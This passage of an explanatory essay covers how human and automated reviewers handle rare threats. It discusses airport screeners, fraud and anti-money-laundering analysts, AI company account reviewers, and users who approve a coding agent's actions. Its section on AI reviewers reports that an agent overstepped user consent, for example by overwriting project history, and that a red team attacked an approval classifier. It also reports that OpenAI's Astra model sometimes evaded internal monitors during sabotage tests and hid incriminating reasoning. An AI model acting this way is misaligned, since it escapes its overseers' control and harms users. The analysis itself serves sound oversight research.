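| Share of cases with a threat | Misses in the 2005 experiment | Misses with the error-minimising criterion | False alarms with that criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss even more rare threats than the volunteers did. The trouble is that this is the wrong aim for an airport. If c is the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a miss, as in the earlier rule for acting on a flag, the best criterion becomes:

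k = d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − b)c/(bL))

When one case in 100 is harmful and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rarity of harm and the severity of a miss cancel out. The reviewer should then be exactly as suspicious as if half the cases were harmful and both errors were equally bad. Reviewers seem to adjust to the share of harmful cases without being told to, but only the operator can tell them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

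Because of this effect, lowering the threshold can reduce the share of harmful cases caught. Suppose a screen flags 80% of harmful cases and half its flags are right. If reviewers miss 7% of the harmful cases they see, the screen and the reviewers together catch about 74%. The operator then lowers the threshold, so that the screen flags 95% of harmful cases but only one flag in 100 is right. If reviewers now miss 30% of the harmful cases they see, the share caught falls to about 67%, and they have far more flags to review.

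Early quitting probably matters less for this kind of review than for baggage screening. Someone comparing two faces has nothing else to search, and Weatherford and colleagues note that studies of that task have consistently failed to find early quitting. An analyst with one flagged payment is in a similar position, but a reviewer reading a long conversation could stop too soon.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

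Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 10%. With feedback on their accuracy after every dot, participants began calling fewer ambiguous dots blue, which is the usual low-prevalence effect, but without feedback they called more of them blue.

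Participants' ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either condition, so only their threshold for answering "yes" had changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback become more cautious because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, while people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no" and start looking harder for a "yes".

Two later experiments had partly similar results. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, rarity hardly changed their misses but increased their false alarms. Wolfe, in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 users of a medical app to pick out melanomas from pictures of skin. With feedback, they missed more melanomas at low prevalence.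 Without it, they missed fewer, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The baggage experiments are hard to apply to flagged accounts or payments, because bank analysts and safety staff seldom learn whether they were right. They may become more suspicious instead of more complacent. The closest experiment to their work is probably one that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, in which people read proposals for scientific studies and were asked to reject unethical ones. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the borderline ones.

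The airport trainees don't fit this pattern neatly, since they had no feedback in the blocks with few threats and still found a smaller share of them. They may have brought a cautious criterion from their training. Lyu and colleagues found that people who first did the dot task with feedback also stayed cautious for a while after the feedback stopped.

### Fake threats in the X-ray stream

Airports counter the low-prevalence effect mainly with threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When an officer spots it, a message immediately explains that it was fake. Many countries require airports to use this system, and in the United States, officers whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training.

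The idea has better support than most of the alternatives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. Other researchers have since tried filming the searchers and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming improved detection overall, but neither method reduced the gap in detection between common and rare targets.

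Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method closer to what airports do. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in one of every ten ordinary displays. About half the students also saw 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among the 250 ordinary ones, and learned afterwards where the T was. These students found more of the ordinary Ts than they did in a session without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed rare. A burst of the kind Wolfe's team had used worked about equally well for the other students.

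Further experiments showed that the benefit is narrow. When participants searched for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the extra displays contained more often. Eye tracking indicated that the extra displays drew people's eyes towards shapes like the practised target. The displays didn't make people inspect more of the picture or lower their criterion. Becker and colleagues conclude that fake targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones. If so, practising on fake versions of known bombs would not help airport screeners find a new kind that looks different.

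The students also saw inserted targets very often. Adding 50 displays with a T to the original 250 raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25% and gave the students 20% more work. To reach that share, an airport would have to put a fake into a quarter of all bags. Airports insert fakes only occasionally, so they presumably get a smaller benefit, though no laboratory experiment has measured how large it is.

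Fake threats must also look real. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 24% of the projected images had visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as an object that couldn't have fitted where it appeared. Officers may learn to recognise the artefacts, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding bombs. Projection also isn't clearly better than having a second person check each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting known cancers into a set of scans did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

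Projection is at least useful for measuring reviewers. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study that measured ordinary fatigue on the job. When the workload was high, checkpoint officers found fewer projected threats after ten minutes at the screen. Such measurements need complete records, and in a 2016 report GAO had to tell the American screening agency to collect complete data on its X-ray operators' performance and analyse it nationally.

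### Fraud analysts and bank investigators

Fraud analysts usually see the model's score when they decide whether a flagged payment is genuine. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested whether that information helps. Working analysts reviewed real card payments with the transaction data alone, with the data and the fraud score, or with the data, the score and an automatically generated explanation of the score.

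The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the data. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy. This is probably because the score gave them an easy answer to rely on. If so, their review would be a weaker second check, just as a second classifier is when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

However, this result is fragile. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a follow-up with three professional analysts in conditions closer to their normal work. The follow-up led to very different conclusions and found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful, though three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

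Other researchers have tried to send each case to the analyst or software most likely to judge it correctly. Jean Alves and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method, which also limits each analyst's workload, reduced the cost of errors by about 8% on average. But the analysts in those tests were simulated, with fixed error rates. Real analysts might perform differently if they were given only the hardest cases, or only the dull ones.

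Banks' and software vendors' claim that false money-laundering alerts wear analysts out is plausible, but a high rate of false alerts doesn't support it. Redhead's interviewees said that 80–90% of alerts were false, and that share would be the same if every analyst were attentive all day. A fall in the share of alerts that lead to reports doesn't prove fatigue either, because the software may have started flagging more harmless customers.

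A bank could measure the decline directly by copying the airports and planting old cases with known outcomes in the queue at random points in a shift. It would then check whether analysts closed more of the guilty ones in the fourth hour than in the first. It could also have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision. To separate fatigue from expectation, it would have to vary the share of planted cases as well as their timing.

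### Staff who review flagged AI accounts

Reviewers at AI companies mostly see accounts rather than individual flags, which should give them a better queue. The earlier classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, so a harmless user who sends 20 requests a day has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag over 30 days, but only a 0.4% chance of three or more. Requiring three flags before anyone looks at an account would remove nearly all such users from the queue. It would help a virologist much less, because a virologist's false flags all have the same cause.

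OpenAI uses thresholds of this kind for suspicious cybersecurity activity and, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, may temporarily cut off an organisation whose traffic exceeds them. If the organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating the system and may flag legitimate security research. It does not report how often its human reviewers are right.

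The experiments don't show which way such reviewers would err. With no feedback, they might treat more and more borderline accounts as dangerous, like the people who read Levari's research proposals. The only mistakes that appeals reveal are false alarms, because dangerous users whom the company cleared don't complain. Reviewers who get only this feedback could well become too lenient. Planted accounts, both dangerous and harmless, would correct this and give the company an error rate.

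### Users who approve an agent's actions

The evidence about users who supervise an AI agent is much better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

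A high approval rate proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless and users should approve them. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of cases in which users reject a plan that Claude presents before starting work. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more convincing. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

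The refusal rate in real use may be higher, because the testers had none of their own files at risk. The decline also may not be due only to fatigue. Each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. Even so, the refusal rate was only 17% near the beginning, so most of the problem appeared before testers had time to get tired.

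Unlike airport officers, Claude Code users can turn the checks off. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts disabled altogether. These users no longer appear in the 97% approval rate, so it understates how much goes through without review.

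Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude's actions and blocks the risky ones. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. This should help the user review them well, because a question that follows repeated blocks is much more likely than a routine prompt to concern something dangerous. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's paused Astra tasks if the pauses stay rare and are mostly justified.

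Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense for a handful of actions, but someone who tries to review every command in a long session will probably end up like the testers.

### AI models as reviewers

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier missed. Using both reviewers would therefore have raised detection to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps they caught fewer because those commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

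Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was making auto mode the default. Its earlier tests were less favorable. The classifier is a two-stage cascade. The first stage tends to block borderline actions, and the second reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after the second. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

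In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted too little evidence that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Human reviewers make a similar error when a long run of harmless cases leads them to expect innocent explanations, but the classifier erred because permission was difficult to judge.

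The classifier's block rate in the experiment stayed flat however long the session was. This is good evidence against the decline seen in the testers, but the experiment didn't test the effect of low prevalence, because Anthropic didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared. There is reason to expect AI reviewers to be less vulnerable to low prevalence than human reviewers, because a model that judges each case in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier cases and can't learn from them that nearly everything is harmless.

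That protection disappears if the operator puts many cases into one conversation to save money. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3, an early language model, tended to repeat the answers that were most common in its prompt's examples or closest to the end. Newer models may do this less. An operator can test for it cheaply by hiding the same harmful case among ten harmless ones, then among 1,000, and comparing the results with a run in which the model sees the case alone.

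AI reviewers have a different weakness, because every copy of a model makes the same mistakes. A trick that fools a classifier once is likely to work again, while ten analysts would probably not all fall for it. But the operator can fix a classifier for every user at once, whereas nearly every remedy for the low-prevalence effect in people has failed. When Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful ones. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

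Unlike a suitcase, an AI agent under review may also influence its reviewer. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

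## Do penalties for missed cases produce too many reports?

When a bank's investigator can't tell whether a customer is laundering money, the bank's safe choice is to file a suspicious activity report. The authorities may fine the bank if it doesn't report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but reporting an innocent customer only adds the work of filing. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) argued that a high enough fine makes banks file so many reports that the authorities can no longer learn anything from them, and so catch fewer launderers than they would with a smaller fine.

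### How a fine can backfire

The model follows a single transfer that may or may not be laundering:

1. The bank decides whether to pay the cost of monitoring the transfer. If it does, the transfer looks either suspicious or normal, and this impression is usually right.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which has a cost of its own.
3. The government sees only whether a report arrived, and chooses how hard to investigate.
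4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's impression is right 90% of the time. Then 180 transfers look suspicious, including 90 that are laundering, and 820 look normal, including 10 that are laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, the government can concentrate on them and, say, uncover the truth about half of them and 1.2% of the others, or about 100 transfers in all. If the bank reports everything, the government has to spread those 100 evenly across all 1,000.

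| | Bank reports what looks suspicious | Bank reports everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 50% | 10% |
| Launderers caught | 45 | 10 |

A bank would report a normal-looking transfer only out of fear of the fine. In the example, such a transfer has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 1.2% chance of finding out if it is. The expected fine for not reporting is about 0.015% of the full fine. If a report costs $100, filing is cheaper once the full fine exceeds about $672,000.

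A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, a bank facing a fine below about $25,500 saves money by not monitoring. Between this limit and the upper one, the bank monitors every transfer and reports only those that look suspicious. Above the upper limit, the outcome is worse than with no fine, because the bank pays for monitoring and for reports that give the government no information. In practice, suspicion comes in degrees, so the reports would presumably lose their value gradually as the fine rises.

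Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If a report cost $1 instead of $100, the bank would report everything once the fine reached about $6,700, but it wouldn't monitor unless the fine was at least about $9,300. No fine would then make the bank both monitor and report selectively. Takáts warned that technology could have this effect.

Takáts based his remedies on the same calculation. The government could lower the fine until banks no longer gain by reporting normal-looking transfers. It could also charge a fee for each report, which in the $1 example would restore the workable range of fines. The bank would then pay for making other reports slightly less informative. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so that the fee changed their behaviour without taxing the industry. Takáts also suggested a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record.

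More surprisingly, Takáts found that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder, which already raises the bank's risk of exposure, and a higher fine as well may push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts therefore thought that raising fines under the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, was an understandable mistake.

All this depends on the strong assumptions that the government can't tell reports filed out of real suspicion from routine ones, never penalises a false report, and can't check afterwards what the bank knew. The government is also assumed to be unable to see directly whether the bank monitored, so one fine has to motivate both monitoring and reporting.

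The weakest assumption is that reports are indistinguishable. Real reports contain names, amounts and an account of what happened, so investigators can rank or search them, and the reports can't become completely worthless. Examiners also inspect banks' monitoring systems, so in principle a regulator could punish a bank that failed to check a customer and be lenient with one that checked but misjudged the customer. Takáts knew that the rules formally punish poor procedures, but thought regulators judged a bank's procedures by the cases the bank had missed.

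### Growth in reports, and how many get used

The US figures Takáts collected fit his model. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) raised its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined. But these figures are weak evidence for the model, because the FBI moved many agents to counterterrorism after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions regardless of what banks did.

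The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing. All institutions together filed fewer than 700,000 in 2004, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million for 2025. Penalties exceeded $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from TD Bank. But more kinds of business have to report than in the 1990s, and online fraud has given them more to report, so the rising count doesn't prove that banks are filing out of fear of penalties.

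The share of reports that police use is more informative, though it is hard to measure. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, covered 19 banks that had filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank among those that kept records of police inquiries, 4% of reports led to one. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up about 10% of reports in the EU, and that this share had hardly changed in a decade. Redhead likewise put the share of reports that were immediately useful to police below 10%, and added that the authorities tell banks little about which reports those are.

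The 4% figure probably understates how often reports are used, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The banks also had an obvious interest in a low number. Still, three sources with different interests and methods all suggest that police act promptly on only a small minority of reports.

Reports are also expensive. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year on anti-money-laundering compliance. That is $3,750 for each suspicious activity report, but the money also paid for 5.2 million cash reports and for checks on customers, so the true cost per report was lower. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) later surveyed 15 large banks and estimated that each report took 21.41 hours of work. FinCEN's own estimate was 1.98 hours (Banking Exchange, *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*).

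If a report really took 21 hours, Takáts's model would predict less over-reporting, because that much work would discourage a bank from filing on a faint suspicion. But the relevant figure is how much more work it takes to file than not to file. A bank has to investigate a serious alert in either case, and many banks have also written up their reasons for not reporting, in case an examiner asks. After that, filing may take very little extra work.

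### Reports that become useful later

Despite the low follow-up rates, police and tax investigators have good reason to value the reports. A report that nobody acts on today stays in a database and may matter years later, when the same name comes up in another case. In a GAO survey published in 2020, more than 70% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in their investigations over a four-year period.

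According to the best published figures, from the IRS (2026), nearly 80% of the cases its criminal investigators handled in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in suspicious activity reports, but only 11.7% of cases began with any kind of report that banks and businesses must file. Reports seem to help far more often with existing cases than with finding new ones. This is a serious problem for Takáts's model, in which reports serve only to tell the government where to look. Large numbers of extra reports about other people hardly hinder an investigator who is searching by name.

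But the 80% is the share of investigations with a report, and a much smaller share of reports are linked to an investigation. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, including terrorism, public corruption and complex financial crime, show about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on the subjects of FBI cases in fiscal 2025, or about 0.4% of the year's filings. The share that gets used is higher, because other agencies also use the database and some of the remaining reports will matter later. But even if it were several times higher, most reports would still go unused.

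The existence of a report on a suspect doesn't prove that the report helped the investigation. The investigation may even have prompted some reports, since a bank that receives a legal demand for a customer's records has a reason to look at the account again. The IRS cites a 98% conviction rate in cases that used the filings, but federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases anyway.

FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users adds little evidence. Of those users, 91% found the information valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that people who get something free will always call it beneficial, and that the government should need a warrant for such searches.

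None of this evidence separates strong reports from weak ones. Investigators could sample closed cases, identify the reports that made a difference, and check how suspicious the bank was when it filed them. If many came from cases the bank nearly dismissed, the weak reports are worth keeping. GAO found that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, and police worried about losing information. But the lost reports wouldn't necessarily be the weakest, because a small transaction can be highly suspicious.

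The nearest thing to a direct test of Takáts's prediction is an Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019). It compared banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors hadn't visited. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that pressure always produces low-quality reports, but it doesn't refute the model, which also predicts that pressure helps at first, when banks aren't looking hard enough. The pressure on Italian banks may have been below the level at which it starts to do damage.

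### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US Treasury now largely shares the banks' complaint. In April 2025 its secretary, Scott Bessent, signalled a shift towards national security priorities and higher-risk activity, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026). That October, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank needn't report a customer just for handling cash in amounts near the $10,000 threshold, and needn't document a decision not to report. The second clarification may matter more than it seems to, because it reduces the work of not filing and so restores some of the extra work that filing takes by comparison.

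In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule that would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to higher-risk ones, and invited comments until 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that FinCEN accepted in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. The rule would also let FinCEN review major supervisory actions before the banking regulators took them, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*.

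The proposal comes close to Takáts's first remedy. A bank that had a sound programme and missed one launderer would have less to fear, though it would not pay a fee for its reports. The risk is that examiners would also become more lenient about weak monitoring. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* argues that compliance usually fails through an accumulation of small weaknesses, such as too few staff or unresolved problems, and that a rule against "pointless" criticism of process will make it harder to step in early. If examiners stop checking the process, fines for missed cases must again give banks their reason to monitor, and that arrangement causes over-reporting in Takáts's model.

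### When an AI company calls the police

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

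O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had been revising its referral rules for several months. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a method and a time before judging that violence may be imminent, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new rules. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. OpenAI repeated the looser criteria in its public policy that April.

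Whether the old threshold was wrong depends on how many other banned accounts looked equally alarming but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and O'Leary didn't give that number. The fact that OpenAI would refer the account today doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, because almost any warning looks sufficient once the outcome is known.

OpenAI nevertheless faces a penalty for the missed case. British Columbia sued it in September 2026 for failing to alert the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to hand over the attacker's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy office for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging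 B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Until someone outside the company can read the attacker's chats, it is hard to judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. With hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals is about one user in a million at most. American businesses file roughly 6,000 times as many suspicious activity reports in an average quarter. If AI companies are heading towards filing too many reports, as banks do, they are at a very early stage.

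A referral can lead to weeks in detention, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information on. The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators had only half the conversation to judge. That is a milder form of the model's assumption that the government can't see what the bank saw.

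OpenAI makes far more reports about child sexual abuse. American law requires companies to report it and fines those that knowingly fail to, so OpenAI's legal position here is much like a bank's. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. But the count is weak evidence of whether OpenAI over-reports, because an illegal image is easier to recognise than a violent intention and because, as OpenAI explains, several reports can concern the same user or item.

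### Whether the bank model fits

When users may be planning violence, AI companies now face part of the incentive that Takáts described. They know far more about their users than the police do, and since Tumbler Ridge, missing an attacker can lead to a lawsuit, a summons from ministers and months of bad headlines. Reporting an innocent user rarely attracts attention. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore report users to the police at a lower probability of danger than would be best for everyone.

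Two things discourage chatbot companies from reporting too much. A company that reports people freely may lose users to a competitor, whereas a bank's customers will find the same reporting rules at other banks. Each referral also currently takes the time of trained reviewers and sometimes outside experts. That cost could fall quickly if companies let an AI assess the conversation and draft the report, and in the model, no level of fine works when reports are cheap to produce.

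Over-reporting would also do more harm here than at banks. An unnecessary bank report mostly sits in a database, while police who receive a warning about a planned killing have to act, perhaps by sending armed officers to someone's home. The argument that reports become useful later is also weaker, because a warning of imminent violence is valuable mainly in the following hours or days. A permanent police archive of people's angriest conversations would also be much more intrusive than an archive of bank transfers.

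If police respond more slowly as referrals increase, or close more cases without contacting anyone, companies may be reporting too much. A rise in referrals, or a fall in the share that are genuine threats, wouldn't show this by itself. Any company that lowers its threshold should expect both, and the extra referrals might still prevent an attack. Attacks are too rare to judge the level of reporting by counting how many were prevented.

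Companies could look for defensive reporting in their records. Reviewers could record how likely they think violence is before deciding whether to refer an account. If the typical estimate among referred accounts fell sharply after a lawsuit, while the mix of flagged accounts stayed the same, fear of liability would be the likely cause. Experienced police officers could also rate referred and unreferred accounts without knowing which were which. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't said which figures the report will contain.

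## Who bears the false alarms?

When a company starts reporting users on weaker evidence, most of the extra reports are likely to concern people who meant no harm, and those people may come mainly from one group. Disparate burden means that false flags and the harm they cause affect some groups more than others. Detecting it requires a separate error rate for each group rather than one rate for everyone, but two reasonable ways of comparing those rates usually give conflicting results.

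### Two kinds of equal treatment

Suppose a screen examines two groups of 10,000 people each. Offenders make up 2% of group A and 1% of group B. In both groups, the screen flags 80% of offenders and 5% of non-offenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offenders | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| False flags | 490 | 495 |
| Precision | 25% | 14% |

An innocent person in either group has a 5% chance of being flagged. But only 14% of the flags in group B are correct, so people in group B could complain that the operator stops them on weaker evidence.

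The operator could respond by being stricter about flagging group B. If it cut the false flags there to 245 and still caught 80 offenders, precision would be 25% in both groups. But innocent members of group A would then be flagged twice as often as those in group B (5% against 2.5%), so group A would have reason to complain.

No cleverer threshold avoids this. The earlier formula for precision can be rearranged to give the false positive rate f from the sensitivity s and the base rate b:

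f = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision

If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different base rates, the false positive rate f must differ between them, unless the screen makes no false flags. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, during a dispute about software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The operator could equalise precision and false positive rates by letting sensitivity differ, but here that would mean catching only about 40% of the offenders in group A, and only offenders would benefit.

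### Body searches at American airports

In the late 1990s, nearly 100 Black women joined a class action against the US Customs Service, according to the notice of a 1999 US House hearing. They alleged that inspectors had singled them out for body searches because of their race and sex.

GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) examined the records of about 102,000 air passengers whom inspectors had searched in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, out of some 140 million arrivals. Inspectors needed stronger grounds for more intrusive searches, so those searches found contraband more often. The rate was 3% for pat-downs, 23% for strip searches and 31% for X-rays.

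Among US citizens searched in 1998, Black women were about 8.7 times as likely as White women to be X-rayed after a pat-down (GAO's summary rounds this to nine), yet their X-rays were less than half as likely to find anything. The ratio for Black and White men was also 8.7, so the racial gap in X-rays was not limited to women. Black women were 1.7 times as likely as White women to be strip-searched, but White men were more likely to be strip-searched than Black men.

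Comparing precision across groups in this way is called the outcome test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker. An inspector who only wants to find drugs should search the people most likely to carry them first. If searches of one group keep finding drugs less often, the inspector could find more by searching fewer people from that group and more from the other. An inspector who doesn't do this is probably requiring less evidence to search people from the first group.

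The test doesn't need data on people who weren't searched, and GAO had none. Without that data, GAO couldn't establish whether inspectors chose too many Black passengers for pat-downs in the first place. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) later correctly reported that GAO had not found unfair selection, but this doesn't show that selection was fair, because GAO lacked the data to detect a problem.

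The test can also go wrong because it should compare success rates for the least suspicious people searched in each group, but the records give only group averages. Suppose inspectors search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs. In one group, 100 people have a 10% chance and 100 have a 50% chance, so 30% of searches find drugs. In another, 100 people have a 10% chance and 100 have a 20% chance, so 15% of searches find drugs. The inspectors used the same threshold for both groups, but the test would wrongly indicate bias against the second.

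It can also miss real bias. The inspectors might search members of a third group whenever the chance of smuggling was at least 5%. If they searched 100 people with a 5% chance and 100 with a 55% chance, the average would again be 30%.

Pooling data from different places can similarly make fair searches look biased. In fiscal 2000, precision was 2.7% at San Francisco and 51.7% at Miami. If inspectors at both airports were perfectly fair, but nine-tenths of one group's searches took place in Miami and nine-tenths of another's in San Francisco, overall precision would be 47% for the first group and 8% for the second.

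Inspectors said they considered where flights came from, but GAO had no data on this. The X-ray figures therefore give strong reason to suspect bias but don't prove it. If flight origin explains the figures, inspectors were probably relying on it too heavily, because the additional X-rays found so little.

In 1999, Customs began to require a supervisor's approval to pat someone down for contraband. It later replaced a list of 43 suspicious signs with six broad categories. The table uses Customs' own figures, which the inspector general did not verify.

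| Fiscal year | Passengers searched | Precision | Black passengers, as a share of those with a recorded race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1999 | 23,108 | 5.7% | 21% |
| 2000 | 9,013 | 14.0% | 27% |
| 2001, first 8 months | 6,103 | 17.3% (first 6 months) | 32% |

These figures imply that searches caught about 1,320 violators in 1999 and 1,260 in 2000, even though Customs searched 14,000 fewer people in the second year. The number of passengers searched without a violation being found fell from roughly 21,800 to 7,750, while drug seizures from passenger searches rose from 514 to 645. Smuggling may have changed between the two years, but most of the searches Customs dropped were probably not worth doing.

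However, searches of White passengers fell by 61% from 1999 to 2000 and searches of Black passengers by only 43%, so the Black share of searches rose. About 2,700 passengers searched in 1999 had no recorded race, but even if all of them had been Black, the Black share that year would have been 30%, still below the 2001 figure. A reform can therefore spare thousands of Black passengers a search and still leave them with a larger share of the remaining searches. The figures can't show whether those remaining searches were fair, because the report doesn't give precision by race and Customs didn't know the race of arriving passengers.

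### Tax audits and the choice of target

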